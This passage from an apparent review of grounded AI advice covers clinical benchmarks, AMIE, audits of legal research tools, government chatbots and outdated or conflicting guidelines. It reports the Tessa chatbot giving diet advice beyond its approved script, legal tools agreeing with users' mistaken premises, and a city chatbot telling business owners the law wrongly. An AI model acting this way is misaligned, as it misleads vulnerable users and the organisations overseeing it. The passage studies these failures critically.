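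For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more is an error, as is recommending one rated 3 or less. Actions in between count as uncertain. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error, provided all three physicians agreed on the severity.

The main score, F, combines precision (P) and recall (R), which the concussion study also measured, but weights mild, moderate and severe items 1, 8 and 24:

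F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a panel scored the helpline's reply to the sleepless texter in this way, with weights of 24 for asking about suicide, 8 for arranging a follow-up and 1 for sleep tips. A reply with only sleep tips has perfect precision, but its recall is 1/33 and its F is 0.06. A reply that only asks about suicide has a recall of 24/33 and an F of 0.84, yet both replies would pass a test that checked only for false statements.

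The share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general or medical language models and four medical products that use retrieval. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

The four retrieval products had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences among them. As a group, they also had higher F scores than the four best general models. Every system did worse when physicians changed irrelevant details of the cases, but the retrieval products declined less than the general models. These results are more favourable to retrieval than those of Kim and colleagues, who found that it did not improve the strongest models.

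Retrieval may not be the cause, though, because a company that sells a medical product also chooses the underlying model and writes detailed instructions for it. An extra instruction to be complete raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the retrieval products. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the products' own carefully written instructions. The products scored higher with or without the extra instruction, so the general models' lack of instructions doesn't explain the whole gap. But having one model review another's answer also raised scores without any retrieval, and a product could do that internally. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to test a product with its document search switched off.

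The ranking has also changed with the models and products. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported that, in the earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS LiSA 1.0, a retrieval product, made 11.9. Companies still advertised their ranks. AMBOSS's *AI Mode* claimed first place among the 31 systems in the earlier version, and after the revision, Mullie (2026) made a similar claim for Doximity, his employer, in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*.

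CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes tests with the opposite result, in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. Part of the testing used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, where a strong model has little to gain from a search.

### Physicians who leave out the model's advice

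Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. They did two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

This experiment provides almost no evidence about grounding, because the chat window gave access to a general model, not a retrieval product. Physicians could use retrieval products in the unrestricted condition, but they chose their own tools, so those who chose a particular product may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

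It is more informative about what happens to a complete answer once a person has it. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. They scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's, because each included actions that the other lacked. A helpline volunteer could make the same mistake by deleting the question about suicide from a good draft because it seemed abrupt.

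Bergamaschi and colleagues found a larger gain when physicians only had to react to a finished plan. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the BMJ Best Practice scenarios, with ordinary references available. They then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and doubled from 30.2% to 60.4% for specialist cases. The quality rating rose for 25.5% of plans and fell for 3.0%.

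The model had searched the web and combined four drafts into one plan, so this study also tested a whole tool. Bergamaschi and colleagues had measured the parts separately, without physicians. Averaged across seven Gemini models, web search raised adherence by 0.8 percentage points and combining drafts raised it by 2.2. Web search can hardly explain much of the physicians' 19.5-point gain. Most of it must have come from what the model already knew and from the chance to reconsider. The study can't separate those two effects because no group took a second look without AI. Searching the right guideline might have added more than searching the web.

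### AMIE and repeated visits

Guidelines often include steps for when the first treatment fails, which a single-question test cannot cover. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's research system AMIE over three visits with each patient. The patients were actors who talked to AMIE or a primary care physician by text chat and reported new symptoms and test results at each visit.

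One part of AMIE talks to the patient, and another plans the care. The planner writes up to five search queries and compares them with the titles and summaries of 627 guidelines, most of them from NICE. It then reads about six guidelines in full, whereas most systems read a few short passages. It drafts four plans, merges them, and cites a guideline for each recommendation. Reading guidelines in full makes the planner less likely to separate a rule from its conditions, but the process can add a delay of up to a minute.

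The 21 physicians had access to the same 627 guidelines. Specialists then rated both sets of plans for 100 scenarios without knowing which came from AMIE.

| Specialists' judgment | AMIE, visits 1, 2 and 3 | Physicians, visits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment agreed with the guidelines | 89%, 91%, 93% | 75%, 76%, 81% |
| Treatment was sufficiently precise | 94%, 90%, 91% | 67%, 70%, 70% |

AMIE did not become less faithful to the guidelines as the case went on, which is reassuring because errors could build up over a conversation. But there were only three visits, and the scenario writers had based every case on guidelines in the collection. AMIE's plans were also rated more appropriate overall at the first visit (88% against 74%), but there was no significant difference at later visits.

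Like the prostate-test study with written cases, this study compares an AI product with doctors. Both sides had the same guidelines, which made the comparison fairer than most, but the consultations did not test AMIE without guidelines. AMIE's advantage could come from using the guidelines better, reading faster or writing more detailed plans. The physicians also had to work by text chat and fill in long forms, which probably suited a language model better.

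Palepu and colleagues separately tested AMIE and physicians on 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, with and without access to official drug information. Both did significantly better with access. On the easier questions, AMIE then scored 73.8% and the physicians 67.4%. The size of AMIE's gain means little, however, because the researchers had kept only questions that a Gemini model needed the drug information to answer.

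### Law students with two kinds of AI

Lawyers have a particular reason to want grounding, because language models sometimes invent court cases. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two tools that might reduce this problem. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources, while o1-preview, an OpenAI model now long out of date, reasons through a problem before answering. The sample was 127 law students, according to the Empirical Economics of AI catalogue entry *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*.

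o1-preview and Vincent AI significantly raised the students' productivity in five of six legal tasks, by 50% to 130%. They helped most with complex work such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. o1-preview also deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations in their work.

This is some of the best evidence that people can use a retrieval tool to work faster without adding invented material. But it compares two products, Vincent AI and o1-preview, that differ in underlying model and interface as well as in retrieval. The students could also correct citations before submitting their work, whereas audits of legal research products examine the products' answers directly.

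Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model. A trial that tested each alone, both together and neither would show whether their benefits are additive, if all four versions used the same interface.

### Testing the guidelines separately

AI Consult would suit a trial of grounding itself, because its guidelines are a block of text in the prompt. Penda could give one group of clinicians the full tool and another group the same tool without that block. The difficulty is the number of visits needed. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

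n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

visits, where p is the error rate and d is the difference to detect. If about half of visits have a treatment error and the guidelines prevent three errors per 100 visits, n is about 4,400. Visits to the same clinician resemble each other, so Agweyu and colleagues increased their own sample by half, which here would give about 6,500 rated visits per group. The first Penda study rated 5,666 in total.

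A trial that measured patient outcomes would have to be much larger. It would need roughly 16,000 patients per group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about the size of the effect that Agweyu and colleagues estimated for the whole tool. The guidelines presumably account for only part of that effect.

A cheaper experiment could use the "shadow mode" that Korom and colleagues built, in which the tool analyses visits without showing its alerts. Penda could run both versions of the prompt on the same visits and ask physicians which alerts were right. Each visit would serve as its own comparison, with no risk to patients. This would measure the effect on the advice, but a trial would still be needed to measure how much of that effect reaches patients.

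## Audits and reported failures of systems in use

Outsiders who test a commercial product can usually only type in questions and read the answers, whereas researchers who build their own retrieval system can also give the model the right passage or remove the documents. Audits can therefore show what kinds of errors a released system makes, but seldom what the same model would have said without documents. Their error rates apply only to the questions the auditors chose. News reports give no error rate, because journalists publish the worst answers without counting the good ones.

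### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, companies selling legal research software told lawyers that retrieval had largely solved the problem of invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims on three products. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, searched court decisions, statutes and regulations. The third, Ask Practical Law AI from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers.

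The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they could not later drop the ones that the products answered well. Of these, 80 were general questions, such as those on the bar exam, 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. In a sample of 48 answers, another grader who had not seen the first scores agreed with 85% of them.

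Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning that it contained a false statement, or misgrounded, meaning that it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They classed refusals and correct answers that lacked citations for the main points as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
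|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

These rates are now out of date. The researchers ran the test between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before the paper came out. Magesh and colleagues reported the same range, 17% to 33%, in the 2025 journal version.

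Lexis+ AI and Practical Law hallucinated about equally often over all the questions, but Practical Law gave fewer complete answers, so a larger share of them, nearly half, were wrong or misgrounded (last column). A system that often declines to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer. Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and left more room for mistakes.

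All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is close to testing the same model with and without documents. But the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made answers such as "I don't know" less common, and nobody outside the company knew what instructions Westlaw's tool had. Retrieval probably reduced hallucinations, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

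Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. They did not intend the hallucination rates they reported as estimates for ordinary legal work.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

The researchers received an answer from Lexis+ AI stating that a new Missouri law made it a misdemeanour to camp on state-owned land without permission. The answer cited a real Missouri Supreme Court decision, but the court had struck the law down in that decision. LexisNexis could still call such a citation free of hallucination, in the narrow sense that it linked to a real case. This kind of error is harder to find than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the decision rather than just search for it.

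The products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers to look for the causes of errors. Sometimes the search had retrieved the wrong passage. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. In other cases the model misread the right passage. Westlaw's tool answered that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage only described an announcement by the game's owner.

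| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, date or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of each product's hallucinations, and one hallucination can have several causes. Based on these figures, better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool probably needed a model that interpreted documents more accurately. But the researchers could not see which excerpts of a document had reached the model, so some apparent misreadings may have been search errors. For example, if the excerpt about camping described the law and stopped before the ruling, the answer accurately reflected it.

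Faithfulness scores like those for the NICE system would not detect that. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the cited authority supports the claim for the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Answers that cite clinical guidelines need much the same test.

A safeguard can also make an answer harder to check. Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those to cases flagged as bad law. This would leave the wrong claim in the answer but remove the citation that could have alerted the reader.

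Asking a second model to check citations does not yet solve the problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that frontier models tend to accept a citation because it matches the topic, and that they approve references that give the right case but the wrong page.

### Later tests of legal tools

Later tests used different questions, so they don't show whether the products have improved since 2024. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which shares a senior researcher with the 2024 audit, tested Westlaw's and Lexis+ AI's tools for surveying state laws. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states, with an answer key drawn from tables that attorneys at the Department of Labor compile every year. Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly, and Lexis+ AI's answered 64% correctly.

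Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. It wrongly named 20 states as allowing food-stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits, in some cases because it had misread laws about child support. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, which suggests that it didn't retrieve the relevant passages. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all at once, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

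The test was somewhat unfair to both products. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut the background to each question. The answer key also had gaps. It marked 181 "yes" answers from the researchers' own system, STARA, as wrong, but 135 of these correctly identified provisions that the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial scores, but on three questions that they checked, only 5 of the 47 Westlaw "yes" answers marked wrong were in fact correct.

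Other products have done better on more typical questions. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI had lawyers and law librarians grade answers to 200 research questions contributed by law firms. Three legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher for the quality of their citations. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared curated databases with the open internet and included no system that answered from memory alone.

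The choice of participants limits how well these scores represent the market. Companies could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. At least one participant was also a customer of Vals AI.

In a laboratory study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four models and asked questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support, depending on the combination and the body of law. The search method affected the results even with GPT-5, the strongest model. On data protection questions, 20% of its answers contained such a claim with keyword search and 36% with vector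 search.

That 20% arose even though only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were unsupported or contradicted, because its answers averaged about 18 claims. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one. A developer can reduce the share of answers with errors by asking for shorter answers, although brevity led to omissions in the hospital study by Ive and colleagues.

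Lawyers still file errors from grounded tools, according to court records. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a case from October in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of these may not involve retrieval, since Afane and colleagues noted, when the total was just over 400, that consumer chatbots accounted for most reported incidents.

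LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes an attorney who defended faulty citations by quoting LexisNexis's promise of accuracy. The court still fined the attorney $3,500. LexisNexis has since talked about reducing hallucinations.

### Government chatbots

New York City launched a chatbot to give business owners official information. In 2024, reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked it whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, and it answered that they did not. Quartz found on the city's own website that refusing such tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also told users that a business could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

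The source was correct on rental assistance, at least, so either the search missed the page or the model misread or ignored it. These two faults need different fixes, but the reporters could not tell which had occurred because they could not see the search results.

The Markup reported in *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) that the city had kept the chatbot online and advised visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning did little to help shopkeepers who needed to know what the law required. Readers kept finding errors, and by January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut the chatbot down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

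The federal government launched a much larger service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Its developers used Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and the site promises answers "only from official government sources".

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) reports for CBS News that the chatbot gave both right and wrong answers to 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. Its health answers cite agencies under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A wrong answer could therefore come from a misread page or from an error on the page itself, and a reader can tell which only by comparing the answer with the cited page.

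Thirty-seven questions are also too few for a useful error rate, and the system was changing. Legum (2026) reported in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot at first contradicted claims by President Trump and that its behaviour changed within hours of launch. The next day, Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users who asked that question got an answer while others got a refusal. An auditor should therefore repeat each question and record the date.

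### Tessa and the unapproved answers

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that took users through a scripted programme about body image. In 2023 Tessa began to give diet advice. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Conason, a clinician who treats people with eating disorders, asked how far to cut her calories to lose weight healthily. Tessa suggested a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day and recommended less sugar and processed food. Conason thought this advice would encourage the symptoms of people with eating disorders.

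This advice came from generated text, not from Tessa's script. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) quoted the head of Cass, which ran Tessa, as saying that the company had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. WYSU (2023) reported that, according to NEDA's chief executive, Cass had done so without the charity's knowledge or approval. One of Tessa's designers told Scripps News that the answers looked like "AI-generated ad-libs".

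Tessa is sometimes cited in arguments about grounding, but none of these accounts describes it searching approved documents. It failed because it could write answers without a source passage to support them. Its advice was fairly ordinary for the general public but went against guidelines because Tessa served people with eating disorders.

Two small studies had found that the scripted version of Tessa reduced users' concerns about weight. Those results no longer applied once Cass had changed the software, but NEDA did not know this. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after a user named Maxwell sent the charity screenshots. A charity that buys a grounded chatbot could require the supplier to announce such changes, and could rerun a fixed set of test questions every week in case the supplier fails to.

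### Reference assistants for clinicians

OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and answers clinicians' questions with references. Independent tests have given conflicting results on whether it beats general models. Vishwanath and Oermann (2025) found that leading general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on exam questions, HealthBench items and 100 real questions from physicians. A journal published the study in June 2026. Two outside experts told JMIR that the physicians' questions were the most compelling part of the study. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had declined.

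A later preprint, Real-POCQi, reached the opposite result. In it, 149 physicians in the matching specialties graded answers to 620 questions that clinicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence scored higher on accuracy and completeness. This account comes from *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by iatroX, another company in the field. Both results could be right, because clinicians probably send OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found it strongest on structured questions based on guidelines and less consistent on complex cases. Like the NOHARM rankings, none of these results isolates the effect of retrieval.

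The evidence on invented references is much clearer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the claims, and the legal products often cited references that did not. OpenEvidence gave about 33 references per prompt, far more than a doctor could open between patients.

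## When the handbook is outdated, silent or in conflict

A model that follows its handbook perfectly also repeats the handbook's mistakes, and a test scored against the same handbook can't detect them. Someone has to study the handbook itself to find them.

### What 102 transplant handbooks contain

American transplant centres publish handbooks for their patients on medicines, check-ups and daily life. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, compared 102 of these handbooks from 23 centres, covering heart, lung, kidney, liver and pancreas transplants. They collected 1,115 questions from patient forums, charities and hospital websites. They looked for answers to 311 general questions in every handbook, and to the rest only in handbooks for the relevant organ.

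A language model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question from one handbook at a time and reported when it found nothing relevant. It then compared the answers in pairs.

Gaps were much more common than disagreements. The model found no answer in 73.6% of 48,056 attempts. The rate was highest for reproductive health (82.1%), and 26 of the handbooks answered at most 5% of the questions on that subject. Some gaps are reasonable, since a handbook for people awaiting a transplant does not need to cover life after it, and staff may give advice in person. In other cases, the search may have missed an answer that was there. An earlier version of the system, which used a smaller model and a different search method, found no answer about 14 percentage points more often.

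At least one answer was missing in 91.1% of the 1.77 million pairs. The table covers the remaining 156,876 pairs, with examples from the team's companion paper, *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026).

| Relationship between the two answers | Share of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 57.3% | One lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them |
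| Same recommendation | 22.9% | Both advise against grapefruit, which interacts with an anti-rejection drug |
| Substantively different | 19.8% | One allows exercise at 6 weeks, the other at 8 to 12 weeks |
| Directly opposed | 0.06% | One accepts a living donor with an incompatible blood group, the other does not |

On some questions, handbooks disagreed more often than not. For dental care after a heart transplant, 52 of the 97 pairs of handbooks that both answered the question differed substantively. A patient who asked a chatbot about this could get different advice depending on which centre's handbook it searched, and might not be told that other centres disagree.

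The 19.8% figure is a rough estimate. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 73% of a sample of 200 pairs, and the model agreed with them least reliably on which answers were substantively different. The model labelled 80 of the 200 pairs as different or opposed in the main analysis, but only 45 when it read shortened answers and chose the label before explaining it.

Some differences are also medically appropriate. One kidney handbook schedules blood tests weekly for the first month and monthly after that, while a lung handbook schedules them every Monday and Thursday for 12 weeks. A chatbot that searched both could give a kidney patient the lung schedule. Li and colleagues recommend that a system label each passage with the organ, stage of care and centre, or search only the guidance of the patient's own centre.

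They also checked whether each centre tends to give similar advice across organs. Handbooks from one centre for different organs gave compatible advice slightly more often than handbooks from different centres for the same organ (86.1% against 83.7%). But the difference almost vanished when they used only handbooks short enough for the model to read whole, so it may come from the search.

### How quickly guidelines go out of date

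In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) checked 17 American guidelines against newer evidence and the opinions of the experts who had written them. They found that seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid, and they could not reach a conclusion about the last. AHRQ (2002), the agency responsible for the guidelines, listed seven as obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on depression, heart failure and unstable angina.

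Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years but only half after 5.8 years. With a constant half-life of 5.8 years, only 65% would still be valid after 3.6 years, so guidelines seem to hold up well at first and then age quickly. The researchers advised reassessing them every three years. The German guideline in the oral cancer experiment was about five years old when Vollmer and colleagues published their results.

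Individual recommendations can expire much sooner. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations that NICE had promised to keep under constant review. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it, and the median drug recommendation lasted 335 days. The pandemic was an extreme case, and an earlier analysis found that NICE's guidelines had a median life of 60 months. Even so, a developer who records only a guideline's publication date will index expired recommendations along with current ones.

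Bergamaschi and colleagues measured the harm an outdated edition can do. They wrote 630 patient scenarios for which BMJ Best Practice had recently changed its advice. One described a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Under the old American guidance, doctors would recommend only lifestyle changes, because his risk was below 10%. The threshold is now 7.5%, so he should also start medication.

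An outdated handbook can be worse than none. Without any documents, seven Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9% of scenarios on average. Giving them the new edition raised this by 15 percentage points. When given the old edition, every model scored lower than it did without documents.

### Two guidelines for one patient

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but many patients have several, and the advice for them can clash. In another of Bergamaschi and colleagues' scenarios, a 68-year-old man with knee arthritis has severe pain after an afternoon of weeding. He also takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Anti-inflammatory tablets are a common treatment for arthritis pain, but they can raise blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, harm the kidneys.

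Suppose a hospital's arthritis guideline recommends the tablets and its blood pressure guideline warns against them for patients on lisinopril. The man asks what he can take for his knee. His question matches the arthritis guideline closely and the blood pressure guideline hardly at all, so the search may return only the first. The model then recommends the tablets and cites the right page. This answer could injure him, even though it is faithful to the retrieved text and concordant with the arthritis guideline.

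If the search returns both guidelines, the model has to reconcile them, which it can do in this case. The reference answer, based on BMJ Best Practice, recommends an anti-inflammatory gel, paracetamol and physiotherapy, and advises avoiding or minimising the tablets. The physician who worked on the scenario also avoided the tablets before seeing any AI advice.

This combination is common enough for editors to have planned for it. But the 354 American monographs in the collection form 62,481 possible pairs, and patients can have three or more conditions. Most pairs never conflict, but no editorial team could check them all. A developer could at least include the patient's other conditions and medicines in the search, so that it may also retrieve the second guideline.

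### Two duties in one code

Rules of conduct can conflict even within one document. The Calgary crisis line, for example, requires volunteers to keep calls confidential, but its "life or limb" policy requires them to alert staff to a risk of harm, which may lead to disclosing the caller's identity.

A teenager might write to this service: "Promise this stays between us? Dad's been drinking and he's gone out to look for Mum." A volunteer then asks a model to draft a reply. The first sentence of the message resembles the confidentiality rule, while the second reveals the danger without mentioning risk or harm. If the search returns only the confidentiality rule, the model may draft a warm promise to tell nobody, which the volunteer can't keep because the other policy requires telling staff immediately.

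Conversely, the model may suggest disclosing a caller's identity when nobody is now in danger, for example if the caller describes an assault from years ago and the search returns only the "life or limb" policy.

A search that finds single rules fairly well can often miss one of a pair. If it finds each rule independently 80% of the time, it returns both 64% of the time and exactly one 32% of the time. When it returns only one, the model may have no sign that a second rule exists. Developers can reduce this risk by storing a rule and its exceptions as one passage, or by linking them so that the search always returns both. The transplant system similarly expanded each matching passage to its whole section and the neighbouring ones, but this helps only when the two rules are close together in the document.

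With both rules in the prompt, the best draft would probably make no promises, ask whether the mother is safe and tell the volunteer to alert staff, who can decide with the volunteer what to do.

### When concordance and good advice differ

Guideline concordance depends on which guideline the marker uses. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. American guidance recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for nearly everyone with diabetes between 40 and 75. The international edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering one only when the risk reaches 10%. Prescribing her a statin would therefore follow the American guidance but depart from NICE's.

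Models tend to give the American answer. Without documents, the seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on American versions of such scenarios than on international ones. Giving them the right edition raised their international scores by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4. The local guideline reduces a bias that the models probably acquired in training.

Good doctors also depart from guidelines on purpose, to take account of what the patient wants, what the clinic can provide and which condition matters most. They may delay a test until the next visit, while a model can list every recommended test without bearing the consequences. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may have lowered the physicians' scores in their study, and cite research in which language models recommended more costly care than the treating doctors did. If a patient declines a recommended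 treatment after a proper discussion, the care may have been excellent but still count as an error in a concordance score.

Experts may even reject the official recommendation. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) updated a ten-year-old recommendation on choosing artificial lenses for cataract patients. In judgments of clinical acceptability, agreement with the original was only 13.3%. Agreement with the updated version was 66.7%, so even the new recommendation remained contested. A model that followed the original would have scored perfectly on concordance while giving advice that few of the assessors accepted.

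### Why a written source is still easier to check

These faults don't justify relying on a model's memory instead, since it may contain the same outdated advice with no date attached. An organisation can find a wrong sentence in its handbook and replace it for every later conversation. Li and colleagues could count the gaps in transplant advice because the centres had written it down. As with America.gov, a reader with the source can tell whether the model misread a page or the page itself is wrong.

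This advantage depends on good record-keeping. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024), guidance from Australia's national medical research council, tells guideline developers to mark recommendations with the date they were last reviewed. A retrieval system could show that date beside each citation and alert staff when a review is overdue.

AI may also reduce the work of keeping the source current. GUIDE, a system built by Lin and colleagues, searches for studies, extracts their results and drafts recommendations, while experts check its work and make the final decisions. In 12 tests based on NICE eye-care guidelines, its recommendations agreed with NICE's 91.67% of the time, and each test took under three hours on average. Without the experts and automatic cross-checks, agreement with NICE on the certainty of the evidence fell from 86% to 69%. Updating a cataract recommendation with GUIDE took less time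 than a human-only update, and assessors' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

### Choosing between sources

When sources conflict, a developer might rank them by date, authority or strength of evidence. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) applies a limited version of this to the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline. The chatbot finds the relevant section, then puts formal recommendations first, tables of criteria second and explanatory text last, regardless of how closely each matches the question.

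Nananukul and Kejriwal tested the chatbot on 30 questions. It answered 19 fully correctly, ten with minor omissions and one incorrectly. They report 96% accuracy, counting the incomplete answers as correct. They did not test the chatbot without the ranking, so the effect of ranking is unknown. The chatbot used only one guideline, so it never had to choose between conflicting sources.

Bergamaschi and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the source before the model reads it works better. Supplying the correct edition raised scores by 15.0 points for updated advice and 18.9 for international advice, while letting the models search the web raised them by only 4.6 and 4.2. The researchers attribute the smaller gains partly to searches that missed recent revisions or returned older and American pages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the models given the correct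 edition also didn't have to find it.

Developers could also send the most contentious questions to a person. Li and colleagues trained a program to predict which transplant questions would produce the most disagreement. Given one high-disagreement question and one other, it ranked them correctly about 77% of the time. However, one of its inputs was the number of handbook pairs with answers to compare, which is known only after an audit, so it can't yet sort new questions as they arrive.

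Ranking also doesn't ensure that the model applies the top-ranked rule correctly. In ClinicBot's demonstration, a man has a fasting glucose of 130. The chatbot retrieves the recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125, and tells him his result indicates prediabetes. Its safety check requires any threshold in the answer to match the guideline exactly, but it does not check whether the patient's number falls within the range.

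## Other ways to hold a model to a guideline

A retrieved passage makes a model's advice more likely to follow the guideline, but the model can still depart from it. Developers can restrict the model further by allowing it only to quote the guideline, by having a program apply the rules, or by checking each draft before anyone sees it. They can also train the model to follow the guideline without having it in the prompt.

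### Quoting without writing

In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) used line selection in a chatbot for University College London Hospital. The model chose which lines of a guideline to show and wrote no medical text itself. Staff can change a rule by editing the guideline. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers.

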